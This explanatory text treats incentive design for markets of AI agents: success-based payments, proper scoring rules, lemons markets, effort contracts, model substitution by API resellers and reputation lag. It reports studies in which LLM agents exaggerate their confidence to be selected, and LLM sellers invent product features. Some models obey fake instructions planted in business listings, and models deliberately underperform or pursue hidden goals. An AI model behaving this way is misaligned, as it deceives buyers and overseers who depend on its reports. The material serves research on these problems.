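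The auction chooses agent 1, although that agent produces the least welfare. Paying only for success does not correct this. To break even, agent 1 would have to charge 30/0.5 = 60 per success, compared with about 67 for agent 3 and 100 for agent 2, so agent 1 would still win. Its price would cover the cost of its failed attempts but not the 210 that the buyer loses each time agent 1 fails.

The buyer therefore needs to know each agent's chance of success. If it asks the agents, gives the task to the one that states the highest chance, and pays a fixed sum for success, every agent will say 100%. The usual VCG payment also fails, because it depends on the winner's own stated chance.

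### Payment that depends on the outcome

Porter and colleagues solve this by basing the payment on whether the agent succeeds instead of on its stated chance of success. Each agent reports its cost and its chance of success, and the buyer chooses the agent whose report gives the highest expected welfare. Let V be the value of the task and W the highest expected welfare available without the chosen agent. The chosen agent receives V − W if it succeeds and pays W if it fails.

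With honest reports, agent 3 wins. The best alternative is agent 2, so W is 110. Agent 3 receives 100 if it succeeds and pays a fine of 110 if it fails, which gives it an average profit of

0.9 × (100 − 60) + 0.1 × (−110 − 60) = 19.

This is exactly the difference between its welfare of 129 and the 110 available without it.

Suppose agent 1 claims that it always succeeds. Its stated welfare is 210 − 30 = 180, so it wins. The best alternative is now agent 3, and W is 129. Agent 1 would receive 81 for success and pay 129 for failure. Its real chance of success is 50%, so it would lose 54 on average, including the cost of the attempt.

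As under the VCG rule, an agent's average profit is the welfare it actually produces minus an amount its own report can't change, so it wants the task only if it is the best agent for it. Porter and colleagues add that the rule still works if agents can deliberately fail to save the cost of trying, as long as the buyer can see whether the task succeeded.

The winner bears all the risk. When agent 3 is chosen, the buyer ends up with 110 in either case, as 210 − 100 after a success or as the fine after a failure. This also protects the buyer from honest mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the welfare loss. If agent 1 believed it always succeeded, it would still win, and welfare would be 75 instead of 129.

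A fine also works only if the agent or its owner can pay it. Agent 3 must be able to lose 170, nearly three times the cost of the work. Porter and colleagues show that the buyer cannot simply drop the fines, because if attempts cost nothing and no agent ever has to pay, every agent will claim to be certain of success. A buyer that can check the agents' costs afterwards can scale the payments down.

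### Tasks that depend on one another

The rule can become too expensive when a job is worthless unless several agents succeed, for the same reason that the VCG rule cost too much for the three-step market report. Porter and colleagues prove that, in general, no rule for such jobs can simultaneously make honesty the best strategy, choose the best agents, leave every agent willing to take part, and protect the buyer from a loss.

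The same impossibility holds when one task cannot start until another is finished. Suppose agent 2 falsely claims that it can do the first step. Agent 1, which should do the second step, will never start and will earn nothing. Agent 1 may therefore gain by lying about its own costs so that the buyer gives it both steps.

Under a modified rule, each agent's payment depends on which tasks it and the other agents actually completed. An agent then does best by being honest if the others are, so honesty is an equilibrium. However, the buyer may lose money.

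### Asking the agents' other clients

Porter and colleagues rely on each agent's estimate of its own reliability. Ramchurn and colleagues object that a client may judge success by different standards. For example, a data centre might count a job as successful when the client thinks it arrived too late. Ramchurn and colleagues' mechanisms therefore combine an agent's own report with reports from other agents that have dealt with it.

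Suppose one client has hired an agent 10 times and was satisfied with 9 jobs, while another was satisfied with 30 out of 50. If they have the same standards, their combined estimate is 39 out of 60, or 65%, well below the first client's 90%.

When agents report on each other's ability, a competitor could give a rival a bad report to get its work. Ramchurn and colleagues propose a mechanism that bases payment on success, and they prove that it makes honest reporting an equilibrium, selects the best agents and gives every agent a reason to take part. An earlier mechanism by some of the same researchers did not base payment on success, which gave agents strong reasons to overstate chances of success.

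The proof assumes that an agent does not care which other agent gets a task. Two agents with the same owner would break this assumption, because one could praise the other and the owner would collect the profit. Finding the best allocation is also slow. A problem with 50 agents and 6 tasks took about a minute, but one with 70 agents and 8 tasks took hours.

### When confidence decides who is selected

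Many systems of language-model agents use a simpler rule, which is to ask each agent how confident it is and select the most confident ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how this rule affects the agents' answers. For each of 200 web searches, six agents found documents, and a platform would use the results of the two that stated the highest confidence. Two of the six agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on smaller Qwen3 models.

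Zhou and colleagues recorded each agent's initial confidence and fixed its search results. They then asked every agent for its confidence again under each of three conditions, including a control in which the agents had no incentive either way. They needed the control because repeating the question alone changed the stated probability by an average of 0.185, up or down.

When agents benefited from being selected and faced no penalty for being wrong, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average compared with the control. Of the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% crossed the cutoff.

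Next, the researchers added a *proper scoring rule*, a payment that is highest on average when an agent states the probability it really believes. They used a form of the Brier score:

1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the result is relevant and 0 if not. Hathidara's training reward for predicting failure has the same form. The score reduced the average rise in confidence to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still crossed the cutoff.

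### Why small exaggerations pay

If an agent believes that its chance of being right is q but states r, its average score is

1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on what the agent states, so exaggerating by d lowers its average score by d². An agent that believes 0.5 and states 0.5 scores 0.75 on average. If it states 0.7, it scores 0.71, which is 0.04 less. If the exaggeration gets it selected, and selection is worth 0.05, it gains 0.01 by lying.

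Increasing the weight of the score deters large exaggerations but not small ones. With ten times the weight, an agent that exaggerates by 0.2 loses 0.4, far more than the benefit. But an agent that needs to exaggerate by only 0.05 to reach the cutoff loses 0.025, so it still gains. Whatever the weight, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by lying, because the loss shrinks with the square of the distance while the benefit stays the same. Each of these lies does limited damage, since it only lets an agent displace one that is slightly better.

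In this experiment the score was too weak to deter large lies either. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so even an agent that exaggerated by 0.9 lost only 0.81 through the score. A perfectly calculating agent would have exaggerated whenever that could get it selected. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that calculated the average payoff of every possible report, the share crossing the cutoff under the ordinary score rose to 75.3%. Some agents in the earlier test may therefore have been honest because they hadn't worked out what a lie would earn them.

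### The proposed repair

Zhou and colleagues propose a rule called *audited pivot scoring*. The platform pays or charges each agent as follows:

- It subtracts the benefit that the agent gets from being selected.
- It credits a selected agent with the value of its result, if the result is good.
- It charges a selected agent for displacing others, by the amount that their expected value would have been higher without it.
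- It adds a proper score for the stated confidence.

The platform must audit results to determine the credit and the score, and it chooses which ones to audit at random. The chance of an audit does not depend on the agent's report or on whether the platform selected the agent. If the platform audits 30% of results, it divides the payments for audited results by 0.3, so the average payment is the same as if it had audited every result.

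Suppose the agent that believes 0.5 competes for a single place with a rival that states 0.6, and a good result is worth 1.

| Part of the average payoff | Agent says 0.5, and the rival is selected | Agent says 0.7 and is selected |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 0.05 |
| Deduction of that benefit | 0 | −0.05 |
| Credit for a good result | 0 | 0.50 |
| Charge for displacing the rival | 0 | −0.60 |
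| Proper score | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Lying now leaves the agent 0.14 worse off. Together, the credit and the charge make the agent bear the loss it causes by displacing a better agent, as in the VCG rule. The score is still needed because without it, the agent could state any probability below 0.6 and get the same result.

The deduction and the score alone would make honesty the best strategy, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work by Craig Boutilier. With only those two, the agent in the example would lose just 0.04 by lying. The credit and the charge provide a wider margin for agents that miscalculate.

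### How well it worked

In the main test of the repair, the agents again had the tool that calculated their payoffs. The tool didn't identify the best report, and the model made the final choice.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Searches with the same ranked selection as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
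| Score and deduction | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement came from deducting the benefit of selection. The simpler version made the same selection as under honest reporting more often than the full rule did, so the extra terms did not clearly help these agents.

They helped more in simulations where a program chose each report using slightly inaccurate payoff estimates. At one level of error, 18.6% of reports changed the selection under the simpler version, compared with 11.2% under the full rule. Giving the score about eight times as much weight gave the simpler version similar protection but also made that part of the payments eight times as large.

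Other simulations show how much strategic reporting can harm the user. Six specialist agents investigated faults in a database, and the platform passed on the findings of two. When a program chose the most profitable report for each agent, the selection met the benchmark's standard for success in 62.7% of cases with the score alone and in 90.7% with audited pivot scoring.

### What the platform has to know

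The repair depends on the platform knowing how much an agent gains from being selected. If the platform underestimates a benefit of 1 by 5%, the remaining 0.05 is enough to make the lie in the example profitable under the simpler version. If the platform overestimates the benefit, agents gain by understating their confidence. In simulations with a 5% error, the full rule reproduced the honest selection in 46.5% of cases and the simpler version in about 15%. Both reproduced it in 100% of cases when the platform had the right figure.

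A platform may know the value of the credits or traffic it hands out, but it is much less likely to know how much an outside owner benefits when its agent is selected. The owner might gain a new customer, useful data or a better reputation. The proof does not cover such benefits, or agents that coordinate their reports or plan for later rounds.

Random audits save work but make payments less predictable. When the platform audited 10% of results, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web searches and 30 times as high in the database task. It audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. The average incentive is the same, but an owner with little money might not accept the risk. The platform also needs results that an auditor can mark as right or wrong.

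Zhou and colleagues did not test the repair on language models without the payoff tool, so it is unclear whether agents without it would understand the rule well enough to report their ability honestly. A platform could supply such a tool, but each agent's owner would have to trust its calculations.

Even a perfect payment rule can reveal only what an agent believes. In the web searches, the agents' initial confidence had an average squared error of 0.414, whereas stating 50% every time would have given 0.25. DeepSeek's error was only 0.138, but its reports were the most exaggerated when a program chose the most profitable reports under the ordinary score. This is probably because its more accurate estimates often left it further below the cutoff, behind overconfident rivals.

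Having the agents discuss their estimates cut the average error from 0.414 to 0.198. But the platform's selections got worse even when agents reported honestly, with a standard measure of search quality falling from 0.453 to 0.364. Better calibration did not improve choices in MarketBench either.

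## What happens when neither ability nor effort can be checked?

The payment rules in the previous section work only if somebody can tell afterwards whether an agent succeeded. For some tasks, nobody can tell in time or at a reasonable price. The buyer then can't judge an agent's ability before hiring it or its effort once the work is done.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Sellers know which cars are defective, but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, who stop selling, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

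The same can happen with agents. Suppose a correct result is worth 10 to a buyer, a wrong one is worth nothing, and four agents offer to do such work:

| Chance of a correct result | Average value to the buyer | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 8 |
| 70% | 7 | 5.50 |
| 50% | 5 | 4.50 |
| 30% | 3 | 2 |

Every agent's work is worth more than it costs, so if each agent does one job, welfare is 1 + 1.50 + 0.50 + 1 = 4. But buyers who can't tell the agents apart will pay no more than the average value of 6. The best agent would lose 2 on every job, so it leaves. The other three agents' work is worth 5 on average, which is less than the 70% agent's cost, so that agent leaves too. The average falls to 4, which is less than the 50% agent's cost, so it also leaves. Only the worst agent is left, at a price of 3, and welfare is 1.

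The market can collapse even if nobody lies, as long as buyers can't tell a true claim from a false one. But if the best agent's cost were 6 or less, all four agents would stay. A market is at risk of collapse when reliable work costs much more than unreliable work.

### What agents publish about themselves

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's model to capability claims. In its example, an agent reviewing a contract hires another to summarise the clauses about which party must cover the other's losses. The hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluently but confuses the parties. It returns a well-organised summary with no sign of the error, and the first agent copies the mistake into the final review.

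The first agent could not have learnt this from an agent card or a tool description, because these cover how to call a skill but not how often it works. Under the current A2A specification, a card must give each skill an identifier, a name, a description and tags, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, which lists no required or optional field for a success rate. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as things the agent "is likely to succeed at", without giving a number. Publishers can now sign their cards, which lets others check who issued a card and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether its claims are accurate. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises developers to treat cards as untrusted input. The main changes to the Model Context Protocol announced in *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) concern sessions, long-running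 work and authorisation, not reliability.

Errors also add up when agents hire one another. If three agents work in a chain where every step must be right, and each agent is right 85% of the time, the final result is right 0.85³, or about 61%, of the time, assuming their errors are independent. The figure would be 55% if no two agents ever failed on the same job, and 85% if they always failed on the same jobs. With independent errors, a check that caught and corrected half the mistakes at each step would raise the figure from 61% to 79%.

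In Mittal's version of the collapse, no agent has to leave the market. Agents can pay to become more reliable, for example by testing their work more carefully. Buyers can't see this investment and pay everyone the same, so an agent that invests raises its costs without earning more, and eventually none invest. Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent is right either 55% or 92% of the time. Half the agents start at 92%, but within a few rounds almost none are still there.

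The paper's simulation used no language models, and Mittal chose the reliability figures, so the results can show only what follows from the assumptions. One assumption is that buyers learn nothing from the work they receive. Real buyers can go back to an agent that served them well, which gives agents a reason to be reliable. The collapse is therefore most likely where buyers rarely hire the same agent twice or can't judge its work even after receiving it.

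### What makes a claim credible

Buyers can believe an agent's claim if making it falsely would cost the agent more than it would gain. If buyers could tell the agents in the table apart, they would pay up to 9 for the 90% agent and 5 for the 50% agent, so the weaker agent could gain 4 per job by passing itself off as the stronger one. A certificate would let buyers tell them apart if the stronger agent could get it for less than 4 and the weaker one could not. Mittal proves a general version of this condition for a market with two types of agent. If the certificate cost everyone 1, both agents would buy it and buyers would learn nothing.

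An agent can back its claim with evidence. Mittal suggests that instead of only listing a skill, an agent could publish that it is right about 91% of the time on a named test of a given size and date, that its accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, and that the claim expires after 30 days. Any agent could make up that accuracy figure, so the claim's reliability depends on the evidence others can check.

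Buyers can also give an agent tasks to which they already know the answers. Suppose an agent must get at least eight out of ten right. The 90% agent passes 93% of the time, and the 50% agent passes 5% of the time. If each attempt costs 1, the stronger agent spends about 1.1 on average to pass, and the weaker one spends about 18. Cheating is not worth it for a single job. But if a pass is good for five jobs, cheating brings in 20, which is more than the 18 spent on passing, so the pass must expire sooner or the test must be harder. The agent must also be unable to tell the test from real work, or its owner could use a better model for the test alone.

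Having every buyer run such tests would be wasteful. Instead, an independent evaluator can test an agent once and issue a signed statement of the result that all buyers can use. Mittal calls this statement an *attestation*.

Finally, a reputation makes an agent risk its future income when it lies. Let g be what an agent gains from one period of overclaiming, p the chance that it is caught in any period, and δ the value it puts on income one period later, as a share of the same income now. Mittal estimates the expected loss from being caught as roughly

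δ/(1 − δ) × p × g.

If δ is 0.9, the loss is 9pg, which exceeds g when p, the chance of being caught, is above 1/9. An agent that can return under a new name loses much less, and one whose errors are never discovered loses nothing.

### Who checks the evaluator?

A buyer that can't judge an agent may be no better at judging the agent's evaluator, and the agent's owner could bribe the evaluator. Mittal compares this problem to website certification, where attackers have compromised some of the certifying authorities. Mittal proposes that evaluators publish the test they used and a signed transcript in a public log that nobody can edit, so that others can repeat the test. Evaluators could also post a bond and lose it if a repeated test showed that they had inflated a result. Buyers that trust no evaluator could run their own tests.

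Mittal concedes that a log exposes invented results but not a biased choice of test, and that others can't repeat a test if its questions are private. As a last resort, buyers would compare the evaluator's predictions with the results they get from the agents. This works only if buyers can eventually tell good results from bad, which the agent reviewing the contract could not do.

Buyers also can't always rely on asking several agents. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. But agents with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, as the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' forecasting experiment did. If the three agents' errors coincide completely, the vote is right only 85% of the time.

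### How buying agents choose

The buyers in Akerlof's model know they can't trust a seller's claims, so they offer less. Language models may be less careful. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid. The study used language models that have all since been replaced.

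GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible customer welfare when they were given the three businesses that best matched each request. But when agents had to search for themselves, longer lists of results led to worse choices. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

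The agents also tended to accept the first offer. In a test with three offers, they chose the first in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Each percentage seems to be based on only about 15 cases, so the differences between models may not mean much, but the overall pattern is clear. Accepting the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but otherwise it rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of for doing better work. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it also explains part of the loss with longer lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them.

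In another test, a business put false claims in its description. In some versions it boasted of invented awards or thousands of satisfied customers, and in others it warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. In the most aggressive versions, it included text made to look like instructions to the buying agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of these manipulation attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the strongest fake instructions. Fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also placed more orders with that business when it invented awards and reviews.

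Ignoring such claims protects buyers, but it doesn't solve Akerlof's problem. A restaurant that really won an award gains nothing by mentioning it if buyers ignore awards they can't verify. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether good businesses would then leave, because their market had no reputations and the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases.

### Paying for effort that nobody sees

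A capable agent can still do a job carelessly. For a language-model agent, effort is mostly computation, such as reasoning, searching or testing its own work, and its owner has to pay for it. Economists call the problem of hidden effort *moral hazard* and the problem of hidden ability *adverse selection*.

Say careful work costs an agent 2 more than careless work and raises its chance of success from 50% to 90%. The buyer can see whether the job succeeded but not how the agent did it. With a fixed fee, the agent earns the same either way, so it saves the 2. If the buyer instead pays a bonus b for success, the agent expects 0.9b − 2 from careful work and 0.5b from careless work. It has no reason to be careless if

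0.9b − 2 ≥ 0.5b, which means b ≥ 5.

With a bonus of 5, a careful agent expects to receive 0.9 × 5 = 4.50. The extra effort costs it 2, which leaves 2.50, the same amount it could expect to earn by being careless. If the buyer cut the bonus to save some of this, the agent would stop making the effort.

This expense can lead buyers to settle for careless work even when careful work would make the two better off together. Suppose success is worth 10 to the buyer and careless work costs nothing. Effort adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 in value and costs 2. But the buyer keeps 9 − 4.50 = 4.50 on average if it pays the bonus, and 5 if it accepts careless work. Careful work raises total welfare whenever success is worth more than 5, but the buyer will pay for it only if success is worth more than 11.25.

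*An overview of incentive contracting* (Kraus, 1996) adapted this branch of economics to programs that hire one another. The buyer looks for the contract that earns it the most, but the agent must expect to earn at least as much as it could elsewhere, and the effort the buyer wants must also be the agent's most profitable choice. If both sides care only about their average earnings, the best contract usually gives the buyer a fixed amount and the agent the rest of what the work is worth.

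In one of Kraus's examples, a user asks an information centre to search its databases. The search will find either 30 relevant documents, worth 50 to the user, or 100, worth 75. A more thorough search makes 100 more likely, but the user can't see how thoroughly the centre searches. The best contract pays the centre 25 more for 100 documents than for 30. The centre then receives the full benefit of a more thorough search, and it chooses to search more thoroughly because that benefit exceeds the cost.

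The buyer in the earlier example could do the same by charging the agent 7 in advance and paying it 10 for success. The agent then breaks even on average if it is careful (9 − 2 − 7 = 0) and loses 2 if it is careless. The buyer ends up with 7 instead of 5. But an agent that is careful and still fails loses 9. Like the fines Porter and colleagues proposed, the contract works only if the agent's owner can afford such losses. An owner that dislikes risk would also want extra pay for bearing it, and Kraus describes a slower procedure for that case. It finds the cheapest contract that would produce each level of effort, then picks the level that leaves the buyer with the most.

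Buyers can also try to observe effort, for instance by inspecting an agent's logs. Kraus cites a proof that imperfect monitoring doesn't help if the agent cares only about its average earnings, although it may help if the agent dislikes risk. The proof doesn't settle whether monitoring helps when the agent can't pay in advance. If the buyer could detect half of all careless jobs and refuse the bonus for them, a careless agent's expected bonus would be only 0.25b, and the bonus needed would fall from 5 to about 3.10.

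All these contracts need a result that both sides accept. A buyer that owes a bonus has a reason to deny that the work succeeded, and some buyers in Diagon underpaid for satisfactory work.

### Do these contracts suit language models?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal-agent theory applies even within a single system, where a supervising agent gives tasks to others. The supervisor can't see everything a subordinate has read, and usually can't see its reasoning or the computation behind it. They also cite experiments in which models secretly pursued goals of their own. If a model deliberately underperforms to gain access to a resource, for example, they would treat it as an employee responding to badly designed incentives, and would look for better ones.

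This position paper doesn't test whether such incentives work on models. A bonus can influence only an agent that wants it. Contract theory fits the decision of an independent agent's owner well, because the owner wants to be paid and decides how much computation the agent may use. A model that has picked up some other goal in training may not respond to the bonus. To offer a suitable reward, the supervisor would have to know the model's goal, which is also hidden.

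### Paying for reported work

A buyer can avoid bonuses by paying for effort directly, and many providers of language models charge by the amount of text their models process. The provider then has a reason to do too much work instead of too little. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, studied this incentive in a common technique where a model answers the same question several times and the provider returns the most frequent answer. More attempts make the answer more reliable, but the user pays for each one.

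Qiu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can bill for unnecessary attempts even if it promises to disclose every attempt and to stop as soon as a published rule shows that the answer is clear enough. The disclosed record can satisfy the rule and pass a strong statistical audit. The audit was designed to wrongly accuse at most 10% of honest providers, and changing that limit made little difference.

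Most users would lose little, but a few would lose a lot. On problems from a mathematics competition, the small model Llama-3.2-3B typically allowed 5 unnecessary attempts per question, but the average was 101 because some questions allowed hundreds or thousands. More than three quarters of school-level problems allowed none. Hard questions allow the most overbilling because the model's answers to them vary more, which makes a long series of attempts look plausible.

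The provider actually runs the extra attempts, so it earns only its profit margin on them. The result also assumes that the auditor checks one record at a time, and an auditor that combined evidence from many questions might notice a provider that cheats often. Special hardware or cryptographic proofs could also show that the provider had followed the rule, but Qiu and colleagues expect these to be difficult or impossible to use with models whose details are secret.

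A fixed price per question would remove the reason to overbill, but it would bring back the reason to do too little. The buyer would again need to pay a bonus for success, and so would need some way to recognise it.

### Penalties without the truth

A platform that can't verify claims may still receive complaints from disappointed customers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reputation system that uses only these complaints, and tests it in a simulated marketplace built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Language models wrote the product listings after seeing some of each product's true features and their rivals' listings. The four models, which included Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, are now old. Even when they were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. When the same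 models acted as buyers, they preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one at least 80% of the time.

Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, and a lower reputation means fewer sales. If the share of customers who complain, D, is above a tolerated level τ, the platform lowers the seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ).

Here c sets the overall severity. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the platform sets τ slightly above an honest seller's expected complaint rate (7.5% in the experiments). The term λr makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less, so each lie draws fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6 and the same complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation.

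The platform can estimate τ from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as honest sellers are common enough. It can't estimate λ this way, because it can't tell from complaints how many misled customers kept quiet. Yang and colleagues had to assume how trust affects complaints.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under five other penalty rules. The rule also had the best results with all four models when both misled customers and honest sellers' lost sales are counted.

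But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became much more honest only when, after their reputation fell, a program also added a note to their prompt telling them to reconsider what might have hurt their sales. When the note stayed in the prompt, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two most dishonest models and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A neutral note at the same times had almost no effect, so the models were not just reacting to an interruption. Without the note, they apparently did not connect their lost sales with their lies. A platform can't force independent owners to add such a note, but an owner whose agent is losing sales has a good reason to do so.

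A calculating seller could limit its lying to stay just below τ. Yang and colleagues estimate that this would mislead 2.3% of customers under their normal assumptions and 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The system fails when misled customers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. This could easily happen with work that agents do for one another. Someone who buys a jacket falsely advertised as waterproof will find out when it rains, but the agent in Mittal's example had no reason to complain about a summary that looked correct.

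## What happens when an agent's ability or costs change?

A test or track record shows how an agent performed in the past. Since then, the provider may have replaced the agent's model without changing the agent's name or description, or the buyer's tasks may have shifted towards ones the agent does badly. Either change can leave the buyer with worse work without the buyer noticing. The agent's costs and other opportunities may also have changed after it accepted a job. The agent notices this first and may want to get out of the contract.

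### A different model under the same name

Many agents send requests over the internet to a model provider's API, some through a reseller, instead of running their own model. The provider or reseller can save money by secretly answering with a smaller model, or with a compressed copy of the requested model that stores its numbers less precisely.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, evaluated ways to detect when a provider has substituted a different model. Statistical tests on the text of the answers needed many queries and failed when the substitution was subtle. Other tests use log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. These contain more information than the text alone, but in commercial services they vary even between identical requests, so these tests failed too. Cai and colleagues recommend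 protected hardware that can prove cryptographically which model ran. It slows the model only modestly, but the provider has to agree to use it.

Averaging can overcome some of this variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends a model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and averages the log probabilities. It then tests whether the averages from two periods differ by more than chance would explain. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider) and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them.

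A change in the provider's hardware or software can also trigger the test, so not all of these were new models. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap method that needs only the output text. But a buyer that starts monitoring after the provider has switched models will not detect the switch.

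To check whether the model was ever the advertised one, a buyer needs a reference to compare it with. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of what a model knows and compares the answers with those from the official service. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider a worthwhile amount, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Providers that send only some requests to a substitute are harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests that went to the substitute, if that model is in its library of known models. A determined provider can also defeat identity checks.

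### What buyers actually receive

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and examined three of them closely. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed an identity test that matches a model's answers to those of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The identity test was right 96% of the time on services whose models the researchers knew.

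A buyer that checked only the model's identity would have missed a large drop in accuracy. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the right model but reduced the amount of reasoning it could do.

These models are now old, but the problem remains. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave suspiciously different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, chance could explain the difference between the two groups (p = 0.07). Among the 24 endpoints in the earlier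 study, price did not predict how much accuracy suffered. Paying more is therefore weak protection at best.

Wu and colleagues also mixed a substitute model's answers with the official model's to see what their test would miss. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10% of the answers sold as Claude Opus 5, the test detected the substitution 94% of the time. When GPT-6 Luna supplied 25% of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra, the detection rate was 4%. Luna is a cheaper relative of Astra and shares some of its knowledge. Detection rates in real use are probably lower, because the researchers chose questions that these substitutes had already got wrong.

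In a second round of measurements 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a warning. One reseller's Astra was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the official service in the first round and 25 points less accurate in the second. Some of the changes may be noise, but a swing that large is hard to explain that way. Even the 30-day expiry period that Mittal suggested for capability claims could be too long for such services.

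### Making honest service profitable

A buyer with many queries can also try to make cheating unprofitable. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, propose rules for a user that divides its queries among several providers. Each provider charges by the token and can cheat by using a cheaper model or by billing for extra text. The user can judge how much each answer is worth, and it announces these rules in advance:

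1. **Test:** Every provider answers the same number of queries. The user calculates each provider's net value, which is the value of its answers minus the payment.
2. **Main work:** The provider with the highest net value gets most of the queries. It keeps getting them as long as its average net value stays close to or above the runner-up's in the test.
3. **First reward:** If the chosen provider met this standard throughout, it gets a batch of queries that the user pays for without checking the answers. Each of the others gets a batch too.
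4. **Second reward:** All providers can get more unchecked queries, and the number rises with their net value in the test.

The user expects providers to cheat on the unchecked queries, where they can send worthless answers and bill for the maximum length. The chance to earn this money gives providers a reason to be honest during the earlier test. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, each dollar of net value that a provider gives the user in the test brings it two dollars from unchecked queries. If it pads its test answers to charge an extra dollar, it gains that dollar but loses two later. Using a cheaper model in the test doesn't pay either, as long as the cheaper model reduces the value to the user by at least as much as it saves the provider.

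During the main work, the best provider doesn't have to be fully honest. Suppose its honest service has a net value of 10 per query and the runner-up's has 7. The best provider can cut quality or pad its bills until the user gets only 7. It keeps the difference of 3, like the winner of a second-price auction. Cao and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee the user any fixed share of that difference, because rewarding the provider for giving it up would take more queries than the user has. In their simulation with a million queries, the best provider earned the most by following the strategy the rules were designed for, and the user got about three quarters of the net value that a fully honest provider would have given.

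The rules depend on providers knowing how good their models are and not colluding. A runner-up could deliberately do badly in the test to lower the standard the winner must meet, as in a bidding ring. The standard also never rises after the test, so if every provider later gets better models, the user may still receive service at the old level.

Padding seems to occur in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, asked models for longer answers and measured how much the length increased. If a provider has already pushed its model to write at length, the model has less room to expand. Of 15 real services, seven behaved as if their providers had done this, although the test can't establish why they behaved that way.

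### Why reputation lags

The standard for the main work applies to the provider's average over that whole phase, so a provider that did well early can do badly later and still meet it. This matters little to a single user that cares about the total. A reputation is also an average, but the buyers who get bad work while it adjusts may not be those who got the earlier good work.

Suppose an agent has completed 95 of 100 tasks successfully when its provider switches to a cheaper model, and its success rate drops to 60%. After n more tasks, its lifetime average will be about

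(95 + 0.6n) / (100 + n),

which takes about 40 tasks to fall below 85%. The agent fails about 16 of those tasks, when its record would have led buyers to expect two failures. If the platform counts only the last 20 tasks, the average falls below 85% after about six.

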